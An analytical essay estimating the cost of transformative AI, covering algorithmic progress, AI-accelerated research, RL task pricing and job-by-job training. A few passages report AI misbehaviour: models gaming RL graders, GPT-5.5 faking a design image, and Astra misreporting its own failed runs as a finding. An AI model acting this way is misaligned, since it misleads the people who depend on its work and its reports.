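If algorithms improve sixfold a year rather than threefold, the training bill after six years is 64 times smaller. Researchers disagree about the rate, and about whether it would continue if companies stopped adding chips.

### How researchers measure the gain

The simplest method is to choose a level of ability and track how much training compute models have needed to reach it. With few models to compare, the estimates are erratic. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. As Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out, that pair alone implies that efficiency rises by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million, a year.

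Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used many more models. No single test covers the whole period, because old tests become too easy and new ones start out too hard. They therefore put 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, using the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with ability. The S-shaped function σ keeps scores between 0 and 100 percent, and a model whose ability equals a test's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues looked for the values that best fit 1,324 test scores. They then separated the effect of computing from the effect of software:

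C = k × ln F + b

Here F is training FLOP, k is how much ability extra computing buys, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, models of different sizes share the same methods and data, so the differences in ability should come from computing. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

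exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. The less extra computing improves ability, the more of the progress must come from software. Estimating k from the first generation of Llama models gives a fivefold yearly gain, while the second generation gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. With statistical error included, the yearly gain could be anything from a factor of 1 (no software progress) to a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

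Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate a threefold yearly gain. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold when it includes post-training, which is everything developers do after a model has learned to predict text, including reinforcement learning. Epoch also cites a twentyfold guess by the researcher Aaron Scher. The last column of the table assumes that chip prices stay the same.

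| Estimate | Yearly gain | Range | Cost in three years of a run that costs $1 billion today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 | $37 million |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | $4.6 million |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 | $1 million |
| Scher | 20-fold | 2 to 200 | $125,000 |

All these methods show large falls in the cost of training a model to a given ability, but they share some faults. Companies with more chips often have better software too, and a statistical model can fail to separate the two effects. Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make one earlier estimate of the rate of progress as much as nine times slower. Little public data exists on the computing used in post-training, which can matter a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The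 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index as 127 and 149. At 15 points a year, that gap is about a year and a half of progress, and much of it came from reinforcement learning.

### Where the gain comes from

A tenfold yearly gain is hard to reconcile with how little the models' designs have changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's software should be about a million times as efficient as that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but the two models' algorithms are fairly similar. Epoch AI thinks much of the gain comes from better data. Developers now filter training text carefully, use AI to write some of it, and tailor it to the tasks they want a model to do well.

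They can also distill a model, which means training it to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability with 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so part of the apparent saving was spent earlier. Distillation can't be the whole explanation. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares families of open models and finds a gain of more than tenfold on one test without distillation or AI-written data.

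Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than half. Together, all the changes they tested reduced it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate savings gives 21.7-fold.

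Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the missing gain appeared only when they increased the computing. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the size of training runs in 2023, they estimated that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352, and that the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data cut it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the 3,360-fold gain they could reconstruct.

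Their largest model had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that they extrapolated from runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to runs of 10^23. They also didn't test better data or post-training. Their work is good evidence that some savings grow with scale, but much weaker evidence that two changes explain most of the progress, especially since 2023.

### Savings that grow with scale

The transformer results fit Erdil's view that the most important software advances help only large models. If that view is right, A in the training-cost formula varies with scale. Gundlach and colleagues replace A with a function f(C), where the new method needs C ÷ f(C) FLOP to match what the old method does with C FLOP. If f is constant, small and large developers save the same proportion of compute, but if f rises with C, as it seems to for the transformer, large developers save a larger proportion.

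This could make transformative AI cheaper or more expensive to train than a constant multiplier suggests. Better algorithms might save more on a run as large as the biological anchors require than anyone has measured at today's scale. But if some of each year's measured gain comes from making training runs bigger, that part will disappear when runs stop growing. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so it is hard to tell from past data how much of the gain came from new ideas and how much from old ideas that help more at larger scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the problem as only weak evidence against extrapolating past progress.

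### Frontier models under 10^26 FLOP

Anthropic has since given evidence that final training runs don't have to be enormous. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in ability. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that many of the models used considerably less, and that Anthropic has confirmed the figure includes post-training. At the chip prices used earlier, 10^26 FLOP costs about $185 million.

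The largest models may still have cost more. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models but not all. Nesov estimates that Claude Fable 5 could have used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and that a run Anthropic has delayed until January 2027 could use about 1.5 × 10^27. At the same prices, those runs would cost about $560 million and $2.8 billion.

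Kaplan added that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high. Researchers use such estimates to calculate algorithmic progress, so they may underestimate it. If a model took only a quarter of the compute that outsiders assumed, its software would be four times as efficient as they calculated. Spread over three years, that correction would raise a sixfold yearly gain to about 9.5-fold.

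This evidence counts against half of Erdil's objection, that new methods help only in much larger training runs. If that were true, models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP should not have kept advancing the frontier. Epoch AI also noticed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely reason. The other half of the objection is that companies need a lot of compute to discover new methods, and we can't infer that amount from the size of a final training run.

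### What it costs to find better algorithms

Final runs took 10 to 23 percent of research computing at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If Anthropic's split is similar, a $185 million final run implies $0.8 billion to $1.9 billion of total research computing, including the run itself. The $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on training models in 2025 would have paid for about 22 final runs at $185 million each.

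Companies need so many experiments partly because the results of small ones can be misleading. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said many software ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Conversely, training GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, but the same method became very important for larger models. An Anthropic researcher interviewed in Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence* describes experiments as a way to reduce uncertainty before the company commits to a big training run.

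A company that learns to train last year's model for a sixth of the price can keep its budget the same and spend the savings on a more capable model or on more experiments. Kaplan thinks algorithms have driven most of the recent progress in AI, but he still calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, by Whitfill and colleagues, builds this dependence into a forecasting model. The model separates computing for training from computing for experiments and assumes that investment in computing also produces better algorithms. From 2018 to 2025, OpenAI's total research computing and the length of the tasks its models could do grew at nearly the same rate. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing also halves the growth rate of task length. This result is a useful warning for anyone who expects algorithms to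 keep improving through a chip shortage, but it isn't evidence against software that improves rapidly by itself, because the model's assumptions rule that out.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Companies might not need more chips if AI took over AI research. Erdil gives about a 10 percent chance that, within a decade, algorithmic progress will become ten times faster for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He expects AI research to be about as hard to automate as remote work in general, because a researcher's job involves much more than writing code and interpreting results. He admits that his arguments are not very strong.

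The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

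Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models less to the tests than its competitors do.

Some of the public evidence comes from programming. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, infers that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' total output, if the new code is as good and concise as the old. Other METR staff disagree with his analysis.

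*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast speeds up overall AI progress by only 15 to 20 percent. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only one part of research labor, labor is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80 percent of progress.

Anthropic's acceleration may have come from training models to reason rather than from AI speeding up research. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025, so it may have gotten the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* supports the 2024 part of this explanation, finding that the best score on its index began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, around the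 time reasoning models appeared.

OpenAI's newer data are harder to explain this way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Since February 2026, pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. Reinforcement learning for reasoning comes after pretraining, so it can't directly account for the change. Larger runs, better data and better algorithms all could, but the loss figures alone aren't enough to separate their effects. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, so the trend may differ for other kinds of text.

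In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration, although AI was writing most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, according to Decrypt. The following month, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI that helps build its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements can be true if new ideas are getting harder to find, because AI could then be doing much of the work needed to keep progress at its old pace.

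### Whether experiments are the limit

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain Anthropic's acceleration, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That still leaves the computing used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, estimates its effect with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

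speed of software progress ∝ L^0.55 × X^0.45

L is research labor by people or AI, and X is the computing available for experiments. If AI doubles L while X stays the same, progress becomes 1.46 times as fast. To double the speed of progress without more computing, L would have to grow to 3.5 times its size.

Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips. If L and X both double, progress doubles, and labor accounts for 55 percent of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55 percent of METR's 80 percent reduces AI's share of the acceleration to 44 percent.

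This correction is reasonable but probably too large. It assumes that Anthropic increased its computing for experiments in proportion to the help its researchers got from AI. Chips are scarce, and those used for experiments can't serve customers, so Anthropic may have added fewer than the formula implies. If it did, more of the acceleration is due to AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, a short period during which Anthropic can still buy chips.

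Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it can compound without more chips depends on the returns to research, r. Doubling the total research effort so far multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2^r. If AI does all the research, and efficiency determines how much research a fixed stock of chips can do, then

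time for total research effort R to double ∝ R^(1 − r)

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, with each doubling taking less time than the one before, and slows when r is below 1.

Forecasters can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Suppose the inputs grow fivefold a year. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, r is ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.4, and progress accelerates, but if they improve threefold, r is about 0.7 and progress slows down. Both rates are well within the range of published estimates, so we can't tell from the measurements so far whether progress will accelerate or slow down.

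### A measurement that could settle it

Savings that grow with scale make r look higher than it is. When a company trains each new model with more compute than the last, some of the measured gain comes from the extra compute. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses a hypothetical example to show how to remove that effect. In the example, a company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. Matching the newer model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so the apparent gain is about 3.3-fold.

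The company should instead train a model with its 2026 methods but only 10^25 FLOP, then work out how much compute the 2025 methods would need to match it. If the answer is 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the gain at constant scale is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, because companies probably measure progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much.

Even a difference this small could change the conclusion. Because r depends on logarithms, going from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold lowers it by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. Epoch AI reports that existing estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the results of such tests, which would cost much less than a new frontier model.

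*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that holds scale fixed. Entrants try to train a small model to a set loss as quickly as possible. But experiments on a small model can't detect improvements that work only on large ones, so AI companies' own tests would be more informative.

Davidson's test would still leave out the cost of discovering the new methods. A company could measure that cost by giving similar research teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute for experiments, then comparing the improvements they find over several months. If the teams with less compute find nearly as many, AI could keep cutting the cost of both development and the final run without many more chips. If they find far fewer, final runs may keep getting cheaper, but developers will still have to pay for the experiments.

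## Whether each kind of work must be taught separately

The cost of finding a better algorithm does not depend on how many jobs the resulting model can do, but the cost of teaching it those jobs may. If one training run produces general ability, the developer pays once for a model that can both keep accounts and design buildings. But if the model needs separate practice material for each job, the cost of creating AI grows with the amount of work it replaces, and the price of a single run leaves out much of that cost.

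Much of the practice material now consists of reinforcement learning (RL) tasks, which are automatically graded problems. Developers train a model on these tasks by having it attempt them and adjusting it according to its scores.

### How developers make and use RL tasks

A reinforcement learning (RL) task has a prompt, which gives the model a goal, and a grader, which scores each attempt. The model works inside an environment, which determines what actions it can take, such as running code or clicking buttons, and what each action does. The model attempts the task many times, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the model's weights so that successful strategies become more likely.

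Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and describe several kinds of environment. One is a software project with a bug, where the grader runs the project's tests to check whether the model has fixed it. Another is an imitation of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, but a programming environment often contains only one task.

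Tasks can be neither too easy nor too hard for the model, because this kind of training compares better attempts with worse ones. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the model learns nothing. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, and one suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 percent of the time. A developer therefore has to keep buying harder tasks as its models improve.

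Graders are hard to build because models find ways to score highly without doing the work. For example, if a programming task is badly prepared, the model can look up the solution in a later version of the project. Builders usually need many rounds of checking to fix these flaws.

Programming is unusually easy to turn into RL tasks because public archives hold millions of real problems with their solutions and tests. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe an automated process that started with 450,000 proposed code changes and produced 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from the code-sharing site GitHub. Most other jobs have no such archive, so developers pay doctors, lawyers and accountants to write tasks and specify what a good answer looks like.

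### What a task is worth

In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) argue that developers should decide how much to spend on a task based on how much compute they will use to train on it. The three founded Mechanize, which sells RL tasks, so they benefit if developers accept the argument.

They valued computing at $15 per million tokens, the price of output from the model Grok 4, because a developer could have sold the same computing to customers at that price. In August 2025 an attempt at a hard task averaged around 100,000 tokens. Attempts were getting about five times longer each year, so they expected 500,000 tokens within a year. They assumed 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek's R1:

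500,000 tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480 per task per run

Developers reuse tasks in later experiments and training runs. Using a task five times brings its computing cost to $2,400. If each attempt takes 100,000 tokens, the five uses cost $480 in total, close to the $500 that developers considered a sensible minimum price for a task at the time.

Erdil and colleagues argue that $100 is too little to pay for a task on which developers spend $2,400 of computing. They predicted that developers would be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. Their computing estimate is reasonable, but it doesn't imply that developers will pay that much. Even if good tasks and computing are both necessary, the best way to split spending between them depends on how much more a model learns from a better task, which they don't estimate.

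In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Ryan Greenblatt reasons similarly but gets smaller numbers. He put the computing for a hard programming task at $10 to $1,000 and thought it could make sense to spend a similar amount on creating the task. When a reader pointed him to Mechanize's estimate, he replied that it was probably at least ten times too high for average spending, because he expected many tasks to be shorter and because token prices include a markup that could easily be threefold. Removing a threefold markup cuts the $2,400 to $800.

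Greenblatt expected developers to spend about a tenth as much on environments as on compute for reinforcement learning. Companies already have an industrial process for buying more chips, but it is hard to increase spending on good tasks quickly. He still expected some high-quality environments to cost as much as Mechanize predicted.

Actual prices lie between the two positions. Barber and Denain report that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, though a task can occasionally cost $20,000. Exclusive rights cost four or five times as much as a shared license. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. Barber and Denain conducted their interviews before the year in Mechanize's prediction had ended, so the interviews don't show whether it came true.

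Total spending fits Greenblatt's view better. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training models in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*. Kourabi and Patel believe that OpenAI spends more on data than Anthropic, but even if OpenAI spent $2 billion on data, that would be about 6 percent of its planned training budget.

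The computing cost in Mechanize's estimate has probably risen since 2025. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, its September 2026 model. At that price, 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens, cost $1,600, or $8,000 if the task is used five times. If developers did spend as much on tasks as on computing, the usual price of a task would now be several thousand dollars.

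### The cost of teaching a whole economy

The following sum is the author's own illustration of what it might cost to teach every occupation separately:

cost = occupations × tasks per occupation × (price of a task + computing to train on it)

This estimate assumes 1,000 occupations and $2,400 of computing per task. The number of tasks each occupation needs is much harder to guess. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, or 30 per occupation. That is enough to test a model but probably far too few to train one. DeepSeek used about 25,000 tasks for programming alone, and its model still couldn't do a programmer's whole job, so the table also includes a million tasks per occupation.

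| Tasks per occupation | At $200 per task | At $2,000 per task | At $20,000 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $78 million | $132 million | $672 million |
| 1,000 | $2.6 billion | $4.4 billion | $22 billion |
| 25,000 | $65 billion | $110 billion | $560 billion |
| 1 million | $2.6 trillion | $4.4 trillion | $22 trillion |

The total cost depends most on the number of tasks per occupation. Raising that number from 30 to 25,000 multiplies the total by more than 800, while raising the price of a task a hundredfold multiplies the total by less than nine. Assuming 500 occupations instead of 1,000 only halves it.

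The number of tasks depends in turn on how much a model can reuse. At 25,000 tasks and $2,000 each, the first occupation costs $110 million to teach. If a share g of that training carries over to every other occupation, the total is

$110 million × (1 + 999 × (1 − g))

With no carryover, the cost is $110 billion. It falls to $11 billion if 90 percent carries over, to $1.2 billion if 99 percent does, and to $110 million if everything does. People who expect one general training run and people who expect job-by-job teaching disagree about g, the share that carries over.

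If training on one job didn't help with others, teaching each job separately would cost $110 billion. That is about half a percent of a year's pay for the world's remote work, and a quarter of the nearly $440 billion that OpenAI expects to spend on training through 2030. Teaching job by job would be affordable overall unless occupations need far more than 25,000 tasks each, or the tasks very quickly stop being useful for training.

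Without carryover, some occupations would be too small to repay the cost of teaching AI to do them. Suppose AI companies receive a tenth of the pay they replace and want to earn back the $110 million cost of teaching one occupation within five years. Ignoring running costs, the occupation's total pay has to be at least $220 million a year, which is 4,400 people earning $50,000 each. Many rare specialties are smaller than that, so companies would have no commercial reason to automate them, and people would keep doing them long after AI had taken over the common office jobs.

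Labor could be a tighter limit than money. Mechanize describes each of its environments as a week's work for one engineer, who fixes a single failure seen in a leading model (Reed, 2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*). At that pace, 25 million tasks would take about 500,000 engineer-years. At $144 an hour, each task would cost $5,760, well above the usual price.

AI can do some of this work, and builders can make many similar tasks in one batch. Greenblatt expects AI's help to grow gradually, and doesn't expect models to suddenly become able to make all their own training material. The people Barber and Denain interviewed found it fairly easy to hire experts, but difficult to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't simply having an AI write the tasks.

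### Why skills might or might not carry over

Mechanize's founders don't expect to teach every job separately forever. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) accept that reinforcement learning tends to produce models that are very good at the tasks they practiced but generalize poorly beyond them. They attribute this to inadequate training environments, and compare today's environments to the text available in 1980, all of which would have been far too little to train GPT-4. With enough rich and varied tasks, they expect models to develop general skill at getting things done, and eventually to learn from their own successes and failures at work. In the sum, g would start low and rise, and the cost of adding another occupation would fall.

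Reed makes the strongest case for the opposite view. He argues that models get good at what they practice, and that for most jobs the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Claude can write compellingly about the board game Dominion, for instance, but the training that taught it this is a poor way to produce a winning player. Programming is an exception because the code online is itself the work.

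Reed doubts that simulations can supply the missing data. Developers can't grade practice at a job they don't understand, and some of the necessary information, such as what customers will choose, doesn't exist until somebody offers them a product. He concludes that AI companies will have to put models to work throughout the economy to get the data, though he admits that part of this is a guess. If he is right, customers would pay for some of the teaching, which would reduce the developer's costs. The teaching would also be slow, because a model can't learn whether a year-long project succeeded until the year is over.

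Results for GPT-6 Astra give some support to both views. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that the model must figure out as it plays. Astra's predecessor scored below 20 percent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. These results count against Reed's claim that models mostly learn what they have practiced, unless OpenAI trained Astra on very similar games.

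Yet Astra's skill at learning new games evidently wasn't enough to make it reliable at office work. It scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, a test of routine work in business software. That was more than double its predecessor's score, but OpenAI had also given Astra "targeted training for professional environments."

Astra also got slightly worse at some professional work. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, found that it improved on several business tests but scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor on a version of GDPval, which means that graders would prefer the older model's work about 56 percent of the time. This decline is hard to explain if all professional work draws on a single general ability.

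### How models do on real work

In early 2026, the researcher Anson Ho tried to get the best available agents to do his own work, and they failed every task (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, Epoch AI). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) extended the test to other regular work at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to employees.

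The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65 percent of the requirements but passed none of the tasks. They may have met the easier requirements first, so the score doesn't mean that they were 65 percent of the way to doing the job. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

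The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment or learning a style from examples. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

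This is a small test at one unusual workplace, whose staff wrote and graded it. It is still good evidence about whole jobs because the models had to find the relevant context and use the office's tools, which most tests don't require.

Models do much better on GDPval, in which experts compare a model's work with a professional's and pick the better one. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9 percent of the time in December 2025, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* later reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 and 80.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

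Newer models are better still, but the latest rankings compare them only with each other, not with people. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. These differences are well within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 would beat the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, about 82 percent of the time.

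Each GDPval task comes with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the model gets only one try. OpenAI acknowledges that the test therefore misses work in which people build up context or improve something over several drafts. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to track real usefulness but say even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do whole jobs.

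The Remote Labor Index uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed, including product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. A typical project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 percent less than a year later. Scale Labs now lists Opus 5.5 at 21.25 percent, or 51 of the 240 projects, and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83 percent. Part of the rise may come from better software around the models and from larger budgets. The limit was originally $30 per project, but it was $150 for Fable 5.

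| Test | Work covered | Result | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own tasks | Regular work at one research organization | 65 percent, but no task passed | Meeting every requirement for an employee |
| GDPval | Short professional tasks in 44 occupations | 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 | Work at least as good as a professional's |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects in 23 fields | 21.25 percent for Opus 5.5 | Work a client would accept in place of a freelancer's |

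On the two larger tests, GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals on 84.9 percent of GDPval tasks but succeeded on only 6.3 percent of the freelance projects. Both tests consist of paid work done on a computer, yet a developer that looked only at GDPval would badly underestimate how much the model still had to be taught.

The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index didn't fall as the time a person needed for a project went up, so project length doesn't explain the gap. Models could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The kind of work mattered more than the amount, as one would expect if models have to learn each kind separately.

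The index also shows why good RL tasks are hard to make in these fields. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to agree with human reviewers about older models' work. When it judged newer models, it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as much as people did. GPT-5.5 had faked one picture of a bathroom design with an image generator, and a reviewer had to open the 3D model to notice. Training a model with such a judge would reward the model for faking pictures.

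### Results that would favor each side

AI companies could measure how much training on some occupations improves a model's work in others. Suppose a company trains one model on tasks from all 44 GDPval occupations and another on tasks from only 40, using the same amount of computing, then tests both on the remaining four. If the first model improves by 20 points on those four and the second by 18, about 90 percent of the improvement carries over from the other occupations. If the second improves by only two points, jobs have to be taught almost one by one. The test should also include longer projects like the freelance ones, because skills might carry over between short tasks but not to whole jobs.

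Outsiders rarely know which tasks a model was trained on, so they have to rely on indirect signs. If each job must be taught separately, scores in a field should jump soon after developers start buying tasks for it, while scores in other fields should hardly change. The thousandth occupation should also need about as many tasks as the tenth. If skills carry over well, scores should rise together, even in fields for which developers have bought few tasks, and each new occupation should need fewer tasks than the last.

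The rise on the Remote Labor Index looks somewhat more like carryover, because developers have bought far more tasks for programming than for design or animation. But Kourabi and Patel report that spending on photography, music and design had already picked up by January 2026, so the improvement could also come from practice in those fields. The index covers only 23 of the 64 fields on Upwork, the site its freelancers came from. The index would be more informative if it added projects from other fields that can be done without talking to clients, especially fields where developers hadn't yet bought tasks.

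Epoch AI's office tasks could provide another test. Nobody has a reliable automatic grader for a research plan or a graphic that has to match a house style, so it is hard to train models on such work with reinforcement learning. If models begin to meet Epoch AI's standard on these tasks before such graders exist, they will probably have learned the necessary judgment from other work.

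## Why the estimates differ and what dates they imply

Estimates of the cost of transformative AI would still be far apart even if everyone agreed on how well skills carry over from one job to another, because they measure the cost of different things.

### Four costs in one year

The table gives four costs for 2026. A person could accept all of them without contradiction.

| What the money buys | Cost in 2026 | Multiple of the row above |
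|---|---|---|
| A final training run of 10^26 FLOP | $140 million | |
| A year of model development at OpenAI | $32 billion | 230 |
| A fleet to match a billion knowledge workers | $11.5 trillion | 360 |
| A year's pay for the world's remote work | $20 trillion | 1.7 |

The cost of the training run assumes H100s that rent for $2 an hour and run at 40 percent of their top speed. At 30 percent, the cost rises to $185 million. The $32 billion is what OpenAI planned to spend on training models this year, about two-thirds of its total computing budget. Its president, Greg Brockman, put that budget at $50 billion in testimony cited in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The fleet consists of 230 million H100s and their data centers. The last row is Erdil's estimate of the wage bill.

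The last row is about 140,000 times the first, entirely because the rows measure different things. Experiments and failed runs explain a factor of four to ten between the first two rows. The rest of that difference comes from OpenAI training many models in a year, probably including some that take far more than 10^26 FLOP. The third row is much larger than the second because running a model in place of a billion people takes far more chips than making it.

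Comparing the price of the chip fleet with one year's wages understates the gap between them, because the fleet lasts for several years. Renting the same chips around the clock would cost about $4 trillion a year, or a fifth of the wages for the work.

The first row is the price of something that already exists. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP, and none of them is transformative. Estimating the cost of transformative AI requires replacing that row with a guess about how much compute would be enough, and people's guesses differ enormously.

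### Disagreements about facts

The next table compares low and high estimates of the same cost, leaving out any so low that today's models have already disproved them.

| Cost | Low estimate | High estimate | Facts in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run for a transformative model, in 2026 | $3 billion | $6,000 trillion | How much computing it needs, and how fast algorithms improve |
| Fleet to match a billion workers | $11.5 trillion | More than $1 million trillion | How much computing matches one person |
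| A year's pay for the work | $20 trillion | $50 trillion | Which jobs to count |

The wage bill is the least disputed of the three. The higher estimate of it, from *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), is about $50 trillion a year for all the world's work, including physical work.

The high estimate for the fleet uses Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure of 10^20 FLOP/s per person. That figure is hard to defend now that AI agents do useful work on about one chip each, although nobody knows how much computing power AI will need for the jobs it can't yet do.

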